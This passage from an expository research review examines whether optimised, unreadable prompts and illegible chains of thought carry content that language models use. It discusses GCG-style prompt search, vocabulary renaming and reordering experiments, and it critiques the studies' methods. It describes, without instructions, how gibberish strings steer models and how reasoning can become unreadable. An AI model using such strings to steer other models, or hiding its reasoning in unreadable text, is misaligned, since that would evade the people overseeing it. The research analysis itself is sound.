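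The second step depends on the question. Duan and colleagues compared the model's activations for the natural and the unnatural context as they fed in more of the same English question. The activations grew more alike, most sharply at words related to the context. Some of this would probably happen with any two contexts, since a growing part of the input is identical, but that doesn't explain why the related words had the largest effect.

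NUS Computing illustrates the point with a problem about geckos. In the original, Brandon sold 86 geckos last year and twice that many the year before. With the noise removed, part of the unnatural version is "twice geckos year before last sold Brandon He", which doesn't show which year had the larger sales. If the question is how many he sold the year before, "twice" clearly applies to that year's sales, and the answer is 172.

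There are also signs that the model reorders the tokens internally. Passing a middle layer's activations through the output layer shows which words those activations make most likely. For the gecko string, this gave a sequence starting "brandon He sold he 86 sold twice", with the subject now in front of the verb. In another test, a simple classifier trained to identify grammatical structure from Llama-3-8B's activations on ordinary English found a sensible sentence fragment in the EcoGardens string. Both results are suggestive, but they are selected examples, and the researchers picked the fragment out of a larger parse tree.

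Duan and colleagues note that a model does not always process an unnatural string on its own as it would the original sentence, and that the string might have a different effect when unrelated text follows it. The usable content therefore comes partly from the question that accompanies the string.

The researchers' most important admission is that performance fell sharply when they barred the original tokens from the search and started without them. The strings that work therefore contain pieces of the original. They suggest that a better search method might remove this limitation, which is possible. So far, they have shown that a search makes a jumble of a sentence's words considerably more useful, including to models not used in the search, but not that a string can carry the sentence's content without some of those words.

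### Newer models

The most recent models in these experiments date from 2024. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication on models released in 2026. Newer models might interpret such strings better, or they might more often respond that the text makes no sense.

The closest recent work, *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026), is about making such prompts readable. It adds to the loss the same kind of fluency term that Melamed and colleagues had tried. The experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from 2024, and 371 pairs of questions and short factual answers. Ordinary GCG, which leaves out the fluency term, often found strings that made the answer more probable than the real question did. The paper's own method starts from a fluent question, tries small random edits, and accepts or rejects each according to the probability of question and answer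 together. It produced the most readable prompts of any method tested, and the answer was only slightly less probable than after the real question.

A prompt therefore does not need to be unreadable to have a strong effect, at least on this task. The extra probability that GCG gains is also weak evidence that its prompts carry usable content. When the target is a single name or date, a string can make it likely just by containing words that often occur near it, even if a model could not recover a question from them.

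## What models learn from regular text that people cannot read

An optimised prompt mixes leftover words with noise, so it is hard to tell what a model gets from each. Ordinary text made unreadable by a known rule is easier to study. The rule determines which regularities survive, so one can test whether they are enough for a model to learn from.

### Renaming and scrambling a five-word language

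Take a language with only five words: "the", "dog", "cat", "sees" and "hears". Every sentence follows the pattern "the dog sees the cat", with two different animals and either verb. This gives four possible sentences, and we can suppose they are equally common.

We can now give each word a new name. "The" becomes "lamp", "dog" becomes "seven", "cat" becomes "quickly", "sees" becomes "blue" and "hears" becomes "of". The result is nonsense to a reader, but all the counts stay the same. "Lamp" makes up two fifths of the text, as "the" did, and "seven" and "quickly" follow it equally often, as "dog" and "cat" followed "the". The table compares this renaming with three ways of scrambling the text.

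| Change to the text | "the dog sees the cat" becomes | What comes after "the" or its new name | Perplexity for a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | the dog sees the cat | "dog" or "cat", half the time each | 1.32 |
| One fixed new name per word | lamp seven blue lamp quickly | "seven" or "quickly", half the time each | 1.32 |
| Same new order for every sentence | cat sees the the dog | "the" or an animal, half the time each | 1.32 |
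| Random new order for each sentence | for example, sees the cat dog the | any of the other four words in the sentence, a quarter of the time each | 2.61 |
| Random word at every position | for example, of quickly of seven lamp | any of the five words, a fifth of the time each | 5 |

Four equally likely sentences of five words give a perplexity of $4^{1/5}\approx 1.32$. Random shuffling produces 120 equally likely strings, for a perplexity of $120^{1/5}\approx 2.61$. Shuffling also permanently destroys information, because "the dog sees the cat" and "the cat sees the dog" lead to the same strings.

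A new model would learn the renamed language as easily as the original because its embeddings start out random, so it doesn't yet associate "lamp" with any meaning. Renaming causes trouble only for a model already trained on the old names.

### AlienLM

Kim and Kang (2026), in *AlienLM*, renamed the whole vocabularies of existing models, apart from a few control tokens. Their aim was privacy. A customer of a commercial model would rename a text before sending it, receive a renamed reply and translate it back. If $\tau$ is the tokeniser and $f$ the rule that swaps each token for another, the renamed version of a text $x$ is

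$$E(x)=\tau^{-1}(f(\tau(x)))$$

Four models were fine-tuned on 450,000 examples in which both the request and the answer were renamed. On seven benchmarks, the models kept more than 81% of their plain-text performance on average.

That figure applies to a carefully chosen renaming. Kim and Kang paired tokens that are spelled differently but have similar embeddings, so some of the meaning remains. In one example, "Please rotate the AWS access key" becomes "Bitte Rotation a Laws accessibility keyValue", and "Bitte" is German for "please". They also included a random renaming as a baseline, which is a cleaner test of whether regularity is enough. The table gives average scores in per cent.

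| Model | Plain text | Similar tokens paired | Random renaming | Similar tokens paired, no fine-tuning | Letter cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.8 | 52.9 | 37.0 | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.6 | 57.3 | 31.2 | 26.1 | 23.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 73.5 | 62.1 | 48.6 | 25.7 | 23.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.2 | 56.6 | 50.2 | 25.0 | 23.5 |

Without fine-tuning, the models were guessing. They got about a quarter of the four-option questions right, half of the two-option ones and almost none of the arithmetic problems. Kim and Kang's measure divides a model's score by its plain-text score, so even guessing counted as keeping 35–40% of performance. If we count only performance above this level, the models kept 70–79% with the chosen renaming and 13–57% with the random one.

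Random renaming hurts performance a lot, even though it preserves every count. The old names evidently still interfere after this much fine-tuning. The losses also vary widely between tasks. With random renaming, Qwen 2.5 14B solved 73.1% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems, about the same as in plain text (72.9%), but scored no better than guessing on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This is likely in part because arithmetic needs a small set of common words, while MMLU needs thousands of rarer ones that the model had little chance to relearn. The fine-tuning also included 150,000 reasoning examples, which probably improved the arithmetic score regardless of the renaming. Even so, the arithmetic result is strong evidence that a model can use text whose tokens have lost all connection with their usual meanings.

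The letter cipher shows that regularity alone isn't sufficient. It replaces each character with another by a fixed rule that a person could undo by hand, but after the same fine-tuning the models still did no better than guessing. The rule applies to letters, while the models receive only tokens. The tokeniser was trained on English, so it splits the ciphered text into unfamiliar tokens with unfamiliar boundaries.

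Models without the special training can't read the renamed text either. Kim and Kang gave GPT-5.1 and two other OpenAI models up to 20 examples with translations, and their attempts at further text scored below 12 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct translation. Learning several renamings is also harder than learning one. A single model that they fine-tuned on five renamings at once averaged 41.3%, compared with 51.0% for models that each learned one. Duan and colleagues' unnatural strings, by contrast, worked on models with no such training, so they can't be a code that only specially trained models can read.

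### Sentences with nonsense words

Models can do a good deal without fine-tuning if the text keeps some of the structure of English. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most content words, such as nouns and verbs, with random pronounceable strings, but kept the word order, function words (such as "the" and "if") and endings like "-ed". In their examples, a recurring word gets the same replacement each time, so this is a partial renaming. They then asked models to translate the result into normal English.

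One passage explains that US federal law overrides state law. It begins "In the Staught Splunk, sprarb phlaint has phlol over any bredge strith's phlaint." Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered almost the whole argument, including the point that federal courts stop a state from enforcing its own law. It replaced the original example, labels on hearing aids, with warnings on cigarettes.

That passage had appeared in the supplementary material of a published paper, so it might have been in the model's training data. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas therefore also tested the model on a sports article the day the article came out. The translation correctly described a football player with 88 receptions for 884 yards and a one-year deal for $12 million. But it named the Giants instead of the Steelers, and it replaced years of "relative mediocrity" with "steady growth".

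One would expect such errors if the remaining structure narrows down the topic and the model fills in the rest with something typical. The numbers had survived in the text, and 88 of something for 884 of something else strongly suggests American football. But the text contained nothing about whether the earlier years were good or bad.

A Reddit post shows how much a single real word can contribute. The writer had bought a Dutch breakfast bacon and wanted to know whether people eat it raw. From the nonsense version of the post, OpenAI's o3 produced a question about whether the flavouring MSG is safe to eat in the United States. When the researchers restored only the word "Netherlands", o3 could make much better use of the remaining nonsense words and produced a question about a smoked Dutch sandwich meat, though it still mistook the pork for beef.

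They also tried replacing every content word in the legal passage with "BLANK", which removes even the pattern of repeated words. Gemini 3 Pro still produced a passage about federal and state law, and correctly named the state as Massachusetts. Nothing in the blanked text points to Massachusetts, so the model must have drawn on something it had learned, whether this passage or the real disputes over that state's tobacco rules. Good translations of well-known material are therefore weaker evidence about reading from structure alone than the sports article is.

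Most of this evidence consists of selected examples. The researchers also used text embeddings to measure how similar the translations were to the originals over a larger set of passages, but this measure mainly reflects whether the topic is right and could easily miss the swap of mediocrity for growth. Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, report that translations are close to the originals "in many cases". They credit structural cues such as function words and grammatical endings with narrowing down what the missing words can mean.

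People also use the form of a nonsense word to guess its meaning. Lewis Carroll's "slithy", for instance, suggests "slimy" and "lithe". Language models do little of this, according to *Pseudowords as probes* (2026). That fits with the nonsense-word results, where the replacements were random and their spelling gave no clues to meaning.

Researchers disagree about what to call this ability. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which tested models on invented languages, argues that plausible meaning explains some answers better than plausible statistics does. It concedes that nearly all its results can be described as pattern matching if patterns can be abstract enough. For unreadable prompts, the source of the information matters more than the label. In the nonsense-word texts, the information comes from English grammar, repeated words, numbers and the model's knowledge of the world.

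### Unusual symbols

Erziev (2025), in *À la recherche du sens perdu*, asked models to say "abracadabra", but replaced each letter of the instruction with a fixed, rarely used Unicode symbol, such as one from Byzantine musical notation. He counted an attempt as successful if the reply contained that word or something close to it. He tried thousands of these alphabets on 14 models, though he tested some models on only part of the set.

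Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, following the instruction in 301 alphabets without any hint that the text needed deciphering. Only six of those alphabets also worked on GPT-4o. The overlap was limited even within the Claude family, as the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded with 93 alphabets, of which 57 were among the 301.

Erziev's proposed explanation starts with the tokeniser, which splits a rare symbol into smaller pieces. In a suitable alphabet, some pieces stay the same from symbol to symbol while others vary with the letter. A model could learn to ignore the constant pieces, as it can ignore an exclamation mark after every letter of a word, and then treat the rest as a simple substitution cipher. He calls this "pure speculation" because the strongest models are proprietary and he couldn't look inside them. He did see DeepSeek-R1 suggest a substitution cipher in its written reasoning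 and then decode the message.

The result is somewhat weaker because the test word, "abracadabra", is famous and has a very distinctive pattern of repeated letters. A model might recognise it without being able to read other text in the same symbols. A test with random words or invented names would rule this out. The experiment still shows that a model can recover an ordinary English instruction written in symbols that look meaningless, and that models differ greatly in which symbols they can handle.

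### Languages that models learn badly

In all these cases, most of the original order survives. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when it doesn't. Noam Chomsky and other linguists had claimed that language models learn impossible human languages as easily as real ones. In response, the team trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled each sentence at random, some reordered it by a fixed rule that depended on its length, and others kept the words in order but moved a grammatical marker to a set number of words after the verb.

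The models learned English more easily than the impossible versions, and they did worst on randomly shuffled text. Even a perfect learner would have higher perplexity on that text because, as in the five-word language, no learner can predict a random order.

The fixed reorderings are more informative. Anyone who knows the rule and the sentence length can restore the original, so a perfect predictor would do as well on the reordered text as on English. The models did worse, so they missed some of the regularity in the text, probably because reordering separates words that help predict one another, such as an adjective and its noun.

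Together with the letter cipher, this limits what we can conclude from AlienLM. Models can use unreadable text if its patterns are easy for them to learn, which means that the patterns are in the tokens they read and related words are close together. Randomly renaming tokens preserves both properties. Optimising a string of tokens may lose one or both, because the search changes words and their order without following a fixed rule.

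### Unreadable text that models write

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and parts of it are sometimes unreadable. These passages could carry content that the model uses later. They could also help regardless of their content by giving the model more computation before it answers, since it does a fixed amount for each token and later tokens can use the results. Or they could do nothing. A first test is to remove the passages and see whether accuracy falls.

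In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small models on artificial problems, such as deciding whether any three entries in a list sum to zero. Some models had to answer at once, while others first produced a row of identical dots. On hard versions of the problem, the models with dots did much better. Identical dots can't record an intermediate result in the text, so the benefit must come from the extra computation.

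The models learned to use the dots only after training on worked solutions whose steps could run in parallel, because dots give a model room for more parallel computation but no way to write down one step and build on it in the next. The result shows that meaningless tokens can help a model trained to use them, but it gives no reason to think that an ordinary chat model benefits from gibberish in its prompt.

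Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined text that 14 reasoning models produced without such deliberate training. Many of them wrote partly illegible reasoning and then gave clear answers. When he made a model answer from only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%. But when he sampled several chains of thought for the same question, the more legible ones were no more or less likely to be right.

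The drop in accuracy suggests that the removed text helped the model, but it doesn't show how. Cutting the text also shortens the reasoning, leaves gaps between steps, and gives the model a kind of text it would not have written. One could separate these effects by replacing the illegible parts with the same number of dots, or with illegible text from an unrelated problem. If accuracy recovered, extra computation would be enough to explain the benefit. If it stayed low, there would be much stronger evidence that the content matters, though the disruption could still have lowered accuracy.

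*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes unreadable text that seems accidental. While training ZAYA1-8B, a small reasoning model, developers at Zyphra noticed brief bursts of random tokens in otherwise sensible reasoning. In one example, a rare foreign character appears while the model is counting brackets, and the model then continues normally.

Their explanation is that a model draws its next token at random, according to the probabilities. ZAYA1-8B has a vocabulary of 262,272 tokens. Nearly all of them are absurd at any given point, but each has some tiny probability. If these absurd tokens together have a one in 100,000 chance of being drawn at each step, a chain of thought of 20,000 tokens will contain at least one of them about 18% of the time. When Washbourne and colleagues looked at the alternatives where an absurd token had been drawn, the most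 likely token was a sensible continuation, often "the".

Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can then reinforce gibberish that first appeared by accident. When a chain of thought ends in the right answer, training makes the tokens in it more probable, including any gibberish. Unreadable tokens can therefore become more common without ever having helped, so their growing frequency doesn't show that the model has found a use for them.

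The developers addressed this with min-p sampling, which rules out any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. In the worst version of the model they tested, this cut the share of responses with flagged gibberish from 19.9% to 0.1%. The drop is less impressive than it looks because their detector flags only rare tokens with a probability below about one in two million, and at the setting they used, min-p removes every such token whenever the most likely token has a probability above about 5%. The detector would also miss gibberish to which the model had come to assign a high probability.

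Washbourne and colleagues do not report accuracy with and without the gibberish. The evidence that it does nothing is that the surrounding text mostly doesn't refer to it and that there were sensible alternatives at the same point. This is fairly convincing for isolated rare tokens, but gibberish that does nothing wouldn't explain the 53% drop that Jose found, unless much of that drop came from the act of removing text.

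Only the texts made by a rule give clear evidence of content, and in each of them the content began as ordinary language. The dots provide extra computation without content, and the bursts in ZAYA1-8B probably provide neither. Jose's illegible reasoning could carry content, provide only extra computation, or do neither.

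## The case that models read the ordinary words in the noise

One of the evil twins that Melamed and colleagues found for "Name two ways to aerate soil." is "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". It looks like noise but contains "aerate soil", "ways" with a meaningless ending, and "két", which is Hungarian for "two". GPT-4's guess at the original prompt was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which contains neither "two" nor "ways", so those must have come from the search.

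On the deflationary view, most optimised prompts are badly written telegrams like this, and models respond to them through the same cues they use in ordinary text. Rakotonirina and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in the study that supplied the film-critic example. After dropping cases where the model's continuation closely matched the real Wikipedia article, which the model might have memorised, they had 208 ten-token prompts for Pythia-6.9B, each with a continuation of about eight tokens. They repeated the main tests on two other Pythia models and three from the OLMo family, which also has public training data.

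The sample includes only searches that succeeded, so it probably favours sentences that a few words can evoke. One of the targets was "for many species of birds and mammals.", which a model might produce after almost any text about forests.

### Removing tokens

The simplest test is to delete tokens and see whether the model's output changes. The researchers removed each token of a prompt in turn, kept the shorter version if the model still produced exactly the same continuation, and repeated this until no further deletion worked. They could shorten 73.2% of the prompts for Pythia-6.9B, and those prompts lost an average of 2.6 of their ten tokens, so about a fifth of all tokens were removable.

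In the film example, the tokens "proper", "SP", "184" and a fragment beginning "Mat" could be removed. With only "pulls", "Ryan", "critics", "embry" and an opening quotation mark left, the model still writes "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The prompt doesn't contain the word "film", but "critics" followed by a quotation mark makes a review a reasonable guess, much as a critic's name and the word "wrote" did at the end of the original passage. "Embry" has no obvious connection with the sentence, yet it could not be removed.

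Rakotonirina and colleagues explain the removable tokens as a by-product of the search, which has to fill ten slots even when seven would be enough. Consistent with this explanation, digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar tokens made up 46.6% of the removed tokens but 24.1% of those that stayed.

The same figures imply that only about 31% of these non-linguistic tokens were removable, compared with 14% of the word-like ones, so most of the apparent junk affected the model's output. A token counted as removable if deleting it left the model's most probable continuation unchanged, but the deletion could still have made that continuation much less probable. The test therefore doesn't show that the removable tokens were "simply ignored by the model", as the researchers describe them.

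### The last token

The last token of a prompt could almost never be removed, and almost any replacement for it ruined the continuation. It is also often the most readable part of the prompt, and in these examples it leads straight into the sentence the model writes next.

| Last token of the optimised prompt | Start of the continuation |
|---|---|
| they | attack the body's own tissues |
| decides | to sell it |
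| where | he was arrested |
| metropolitan | area was still in its infancy |
| coincide | with the Garden State Parkway |

To check this over the whole set, Rakotonirina and colleagues counted how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. Most pairs inside the optimised prompts never occur there. But the pair made up of the prompt's last token and the continuation's first token was about as common as pairs in natural text.

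One would expect this from a model that predicts one token at a time. The prompt has to lead the model to the right first word of the target, and the prompt's last token influences that word most directly. Once the model has written "The film is a mess, but", it relies heavily on those words to predict the rest. The earlier prompt tokens mostly have to set the topic, which they can do without forming a sentence.

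### Keywords and fillers

Next, the researchers replaced each remaining token in the shortened prompts, one at a time, with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the Pile. They compared each new continuation with the old one using BLEU, scored here from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical wording.

One prompt contains the words "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides", and the effect of changing it is easy to follow.

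| Change to the prompt | Continuation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | to sell it to pay off her debts. | 1 |
| "Anne" becomes "Im" | to sell it to a wealthy collector. | 0.32 |
| "creditors" becomes "()" | to take a break from her work and go for a walk. | 0.02 |

Nearly every part of the original continuation can be traced to a word in the prompt. "To" often follows "decides", the painting is something to sell, "creditors" explains the debts, and "Anne" explains "her". Without "creditors", the reason for selling also disappears. A person who read the prompt as a telegram might have predicted something similar.

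Other tokens matter much less. When a prompt ends in "unbelievable deep intuitive", the model continues with "understanding of the human condition." It does the same when "lands" replaces "unbelievable", so "deep intuitive" is enough to produce that continuation. "Unbelievable" is an English word but contributes little here, so one can't find the important tokens just by looking for real words.

Rakotonirina and colleagues call a replacement *equivalent* if the continuation doesn't change. About 76% of tokens had at least one equivalent. The average number of equivalents was 302.8, but the median was 15, because a minority of tokens had very many.

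| Type of token | Average number of equivalents | Median | Share with more than 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-like | 237.6 | 9 | 34% |
| Non-linguistic | 512.1 | 73.5 | 55% |

They use this difference to divide the tokens into *keywords*, which have few equivalents, and *fillers*, which have many but which the model still needs. A keyword's equivalents tend to be related to it in meaning. For example, "Irish" can replace "Ireland", and "Iran" can replace "Tehran". Some relations are loose, such as "then" for "before". A filler's equivalents are often unrelated to one another, and many are digits, pieces of words or common surnames such as Moore, Brown and Smith.

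Some fillers may carry a little meaning of their own. If any of several surnames works, the model may need a typical name, and if any number works, it may need a date or a quantity. The researchers suggest this too. Other fillers may just keep neighbouring tokens apart, since deleting a token can join two fragments into what looks like a different word.

The word "filler" also makes these tokens sound more interchangeable than they are. In the researchers' examples, a token counts as flexible if it has more than 50 equivalents, which is only 0.5% of the replacements tried. Even at the average of 302.8 equivalents, about 97% of replacements changed the continuation in some way.

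That may explain an apparent conflict with Melamed and colleagues, who found that random replacements damaged evil twins more than natural prompts and concluded that even the strange tokens matter. According to Rakotonirina and colleagues, that experiment always used the same replacement, a symbol for an unknown token. If only a few hundred of 10,000 substitutes work in place of a filler token, one arbitrary symbol will usually fail, even though the original token had no special meaning.

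When a replacement changes the continuation only slightly, the change sometimes makes sense. One prompt containing "Phoenix" led the model to write "making it the largest city in Arizona". When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix", the model wrote "Canada" instead of "Arizona", which is also correct. The model evidently used facts associated with the city's name, as it would in an ordinary sentence.

The researchers looked for this pattern in all the cases where exactly one word of the continuation changed, about 3% of the total, using a separate program to score how similar words are in meaning. The replacement token was closer to the new word than to the old one in 59% of these cases, compared with 48% for the original token. This difference is in the expected direction but small, so the Phoenix prompt illustrates the pattern well but is not typical.

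### Why a list of keywords isn't enough

Rakotonirina and colleagues expected the prompts to work much like bags of words. They thought the last token would have to stay in place, but the others could be rearranged fairly freely.

Shuffling all the tokens of the shortened prompts lowered the average BLEU score to 0.03. When the last token stayed in place, the score was still only 0.06. These prompts had all the same keywords and the token that leads into the continuation, but the model usually wrote something else. The model's output therefore depends on the order of the tokens as well as on which tokens are present.

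One possible reason is that the prompts contain short stretches that have to stay together. Many words consist of several tokens, so shuffling the tokens breaks those words up. The researchers also found that, among neighbouring pairs that occur in the Pile in either order, the prompt used the more common order in 60.5% of cases. Chance would give about 50%, so the prompts have some natural ordering, though not much.

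The model may have kept the topic despite the low scores, because BLEU measures wording and is harsh on short sentences. In one of the replacement tests, "the establishment of a police force" became "the appointment of a police magistrate", which scored only 0.19. A shuffled prompt might often produce a sentence on the right subject and still score close to zero. These results show that the keywords alone don't determine the exact sentence, but they may still determine what it is about.

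Melamed and colleagues found that shuffling disturbed natural prompts more than their twins on Pythia models. The later study found a small difference in the same direction. Its natural prompts scored 0.02 after shuffling, or 0.03 with the last token in place, slightly below the optimised ones. The two studies' findings are compatible because a twin can be less sensitive to order than a natural prompt and still depend on it heavily.

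### Can people pick out the important tokens?

If an optimised prompt works through ordinary cues, people should be able to find them. The four researchers labelled 1,971 tokens from the Pythia-6.9B prompts as important or unimportant for the continuation. The tokens they marked as important had a median of 2 equivalents, while the rest had a median of 35, according to the appendix. (The main text gives 15 for the rest, which is also the median for all tokens.) The pattern held for both word-like and non-linguistic tokens.

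On the 50 tokens that all four annotators labelled, all four agreed in 63.3% of cases, and at least three agreed in 89.8%. Coin flips would give 12.5% and 62.5%, so the labels reflect a shared judgement.

But the annotators had designed the study, and they saw the continuation before they labelled anything. Someone who knows that the model wrote "from the Greek Orthodox Church" can easily point to "Greece" and "Catholics" in the prompt. The labels therefore show only that the prompts make some sense in hindsight. A stricter test would give independent readers only the prompt and ask them to choose the real continuation from several candidates. They would probably do well with Anne's painting and badly with "pulls Ryan critics embry".

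### The same tests on ordinary text

The most important part of the study is the control, in which the researchers ran the same tests on the original Wikipedia passages. Without it, the results could reflect a way of reading that models use only for strange input.

Researchers could shorten more than 99.5% of the natural prompts for Pythia-6.9B without changing a word of the model's continuation. On average, they removed 23.8 of about 39 tokens, or 61%. In 95% of the prompts, they removed some of the last ten tokens, so the removed text wasn't just old context from the start of the passage. One passage ended "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", and the model continued "of which would come from the Treasury." The removable tokens included "the Government for", even though the sentence makes no sense without them.

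The table gives the results for all six models. The averages include prompts that the researchers couldn't shorten, so the figure for Pythia-6.9B is 1.9 instead of 2.6.

| Model | Number of optimised prompts | Optimised prompts with a removable token | Tokens removed, of 10 | Natural prompts with a removable token | Tokens removed, of about 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,473 | 60% | 1.2 | 99% | 21.9 |
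| Pythia-6.9B | 208 | 73% | 1.9 | over 99% | 23.8 |
| Pythia-12B | 129 | 86% | 2.9 | 100% | 23.8 |
| OLMo-1B | 500 | 60% | 1.2 | 100% | 23.4 |
| OLMo-7B | 115 | 60% | 1.2 | 100% | 24.0 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 104 | 27% | 0.4 | 92% | 21.4 |

The other tests gave similar results. The last token of a natural prompt was by far the hardest to remove, even more so than in the optimised prompts. Natural prompts also contained keywords, which had a few related equivalents, and fillers, which had many unrelated ones.

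This is good evidence that models can produce a sensible continuation without a grammatical sentence, and that the roles tokens play in an optimised prompt aren't unique to gibberish. A shortened natural prompt is itself a kind of optimised prompt, made by a search that can only delete text. GCG swaps tokens, so it can move much further from ordinary text.

It is less clear how far the comparison holds. After shortening, the natural prompts still had about 15 tokens, while the optimised ones did the same job with about eight, and more of those tokens were necessary. The shortened natural prompts also keep some ordinary word sequences, while most neighbouring pairs in the optimised prompts never occur in the Pile. And deleting tokens can affect two prompts in similar ways even if the model processes them differently. Rakotonirina and colleagues themselves cite earlier work on activations in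 which optimised and natural prompts often followed different paths.

OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only one of the six models trained to follow instructions, fits the account least well. Almost no tokens could be removed from its optimised prompts. It is hard to say why with about 100 prompts from one such model, but safety researchers care most about chat models.

The tokens that can be removed from natural text may also depend on the task. In the Wikipedia passages, the tokens removed most often were common function words and punctuation. *DiffuMask* (2026), which presents a tool for shortening prompts, found a different pattern in a small sample from three datasets, including restaurant-style reviews and arithmetic problems. The removed tokens had roughly the same mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech as the full prompts. So ordinary prompts contain a good deal of redundancy beyond their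 function words.

The lack of grammar in optimised prompts doesn't count against the deflationary view, since the basic search doesn't reward fluency. Adding a fluency term doesn't always make the prompts fluent, either. When Nando Tezoh and colleagues added one and started GCG from random tokens, the prompts were still noticeably less fluent than real questions.

### Real words and transfer

The deflationary view also implies that prompts with more real words should transfer to more models, because models trained on English share English words even when their tokenisers and quirks differ.

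Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) tested this on an earlier generation of models in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* They used AutoPrompt to find five-token prompts for 41 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace. The model had to fill in a blank at the end of each prompt. They then tried each prompt on 15 models, including BERT, GPT-2 and T5.

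Prompts usually did worse on models other than the one used in the search. To make them work better across models, the researchers had one model propose replacements and another choose among them. The best combination, BERT-base with T5-large, gave an average accuracy of 29.5% across the 15 models, compared with 26.9% for prompts found on BERT-base alone. Its prompts also contained a higher share of real English words, at 86.0%, compared with 81.7% for BERT-base alone and 99.4% for prompts written by people.

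A plausible reason is that another model's tokeniser may split invented words such as "slalomgraphers" in different places.

The evidence for a link between real words and transfer is weak, though. Combining BERT-base with GPT-2-medium raised the share of real words further, to 88.6%, but average accuracy was only 27.0%, barely better than with BERT-base alone. The best-transferring prompts were also less similar in meaning to the human-written ones than BERT-base's own prompts were, contrary to another of the researchers' predictions. All these averages are close to 26.9%, the score for always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact. Some of what transfers may be little more than a push towards a typical answer, such as a big city for a birthplace.

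Two other findings fit the later study better. Shuffling the five tokens removed most of the prompts' accuracy. The best-transferring prompts kept 27.9% of their accuracy on the model that had proposed the replacements, and those from BERT-base alone kept 23.0%. Deleting the last token hurt the prompts more than deleting any other. This surprised Rakotonirina and colleagues, because BERT reads text in both directions and nothing in its design favours the end of a prompt. But the blank always came right after the last token, so the effect may again come from the link between neighbouring words.

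### Reordered sentences

Evidence that models can handle jumbled words predates this work on optimised prompts. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) studied a task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "Boats in daily use lie within feet of the fashionable bars and restaurants" implies that boats are close to bars and restaurants. When the researchers reordered both sentences so that no word kept its place, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, still gave the right answer.

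They tried 100 reorderings of each pair in a standard test set. In their headline result, RoBERTa gave the right label for at least one reordering of 98.7% of pairs, compared with 90.6% accuracy on the normal sentences. The 98.7% figure is not very informative, because with three possible labels, random guessing would almost always get at least one of 100 attempts right.

A better measure is how often RoBERTa labeled reordered pairs correctly. When it had judged the original pair correctly, it labeled 70.7% of the reorderings correctly, about twice the rate expected from guessing. A pure bag-of-words model would score 100% here, since the words are unchanged. When RoBERTa had judged the original pair wrongly, it labeled 38.3% of the reorderings correctly, whereas a bag-of-words model would repeat its mistake every time. So RoBERTa relied mostly on the words, but order had some effect.

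Two experts who labelled 200 reordered pairs got 58% and 38% right. Sinha and colleagues take this as a sign that the models don't process language as people do. They may be right, but they had chosen only reorderings that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so its score on this set was guaranteed to be 100%.

Models can tolerate jumbled words here because the task requires little information. Choosing among three labels may require only a few informative words, such as a "not" in one of two sentences that otherwise share the same vocabulary. Reproducing an exact eight-token sentence requires much more, and shuffling ruined performance on that task. Duan and colleagues' results with unnatural strings fit the same pattern, since shuffled words were much more useful for questions about a single fact than for arithmetic.

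*Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), a related study also led by Sinha, trained BERT-type models on scrambled sentences and then fine-tuned them on ordinary tasks. Sinha and colleagues reported that these models came remarkably close to the performance of normally trained models. Their explanation is that much of the benefit of training comes from learning which words tend to occur together, and scrambled sentences preserve a lot of that information.

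Training can reduce this tolerance. When Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about reordered sentences, the share of pairs with at least one accepted reordering fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on normal sentences stayed the same. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) described models that learned to label reordered input as invalid, including on a test set they hadn't seen in training. Models accept jumbled text partly because ordinary training does little to teach them to reject it.

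### What keywords leave unexplained

The best argument against the view that models just read the ordinary words in the noise is that the strings Duan and colleagues found by search beat both the shuffled words and the shortened texts. The presence of the right words therefore can't be all that matters.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Duan and colleagues also think that models start from keywords, and their search did much worse without the original words. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that order matters and that the model needs most of the tokens that aren't keywords. Both groups accept that ordinary words are necessary, but it's unclear whether the search adds anything beyond a helpful arrangement of those words.

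An experiment could separate the two by comparing three versions of each unnatural string. The first would be the string found by the full search, unchanged. The second would be the same string with every token replaced at random except the original words and any translations of them. The third would come from a search that can only rearrange or repeat the original words, with the same number of trials and the same scoring models as the full search. Because only a small share of possible replacements work even for a filler token, the researchers would have to try many random versions of the second string and use the scoring models to pick the best. They would then test all three versions on models not used in any search.

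If the first version did as well as the third, arrangement would explain all of the advantage, and the deflationary view would be right about these strings. If the second did as well as the third but the first did worse, the surrounding tokens would matter only as spacing. To support the claim that unreadable strings carry content of their own, the third version would have to beat both of the others on models whose gradients and scores played no part in the search.

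## The case that unreadable prompts exploit flaws

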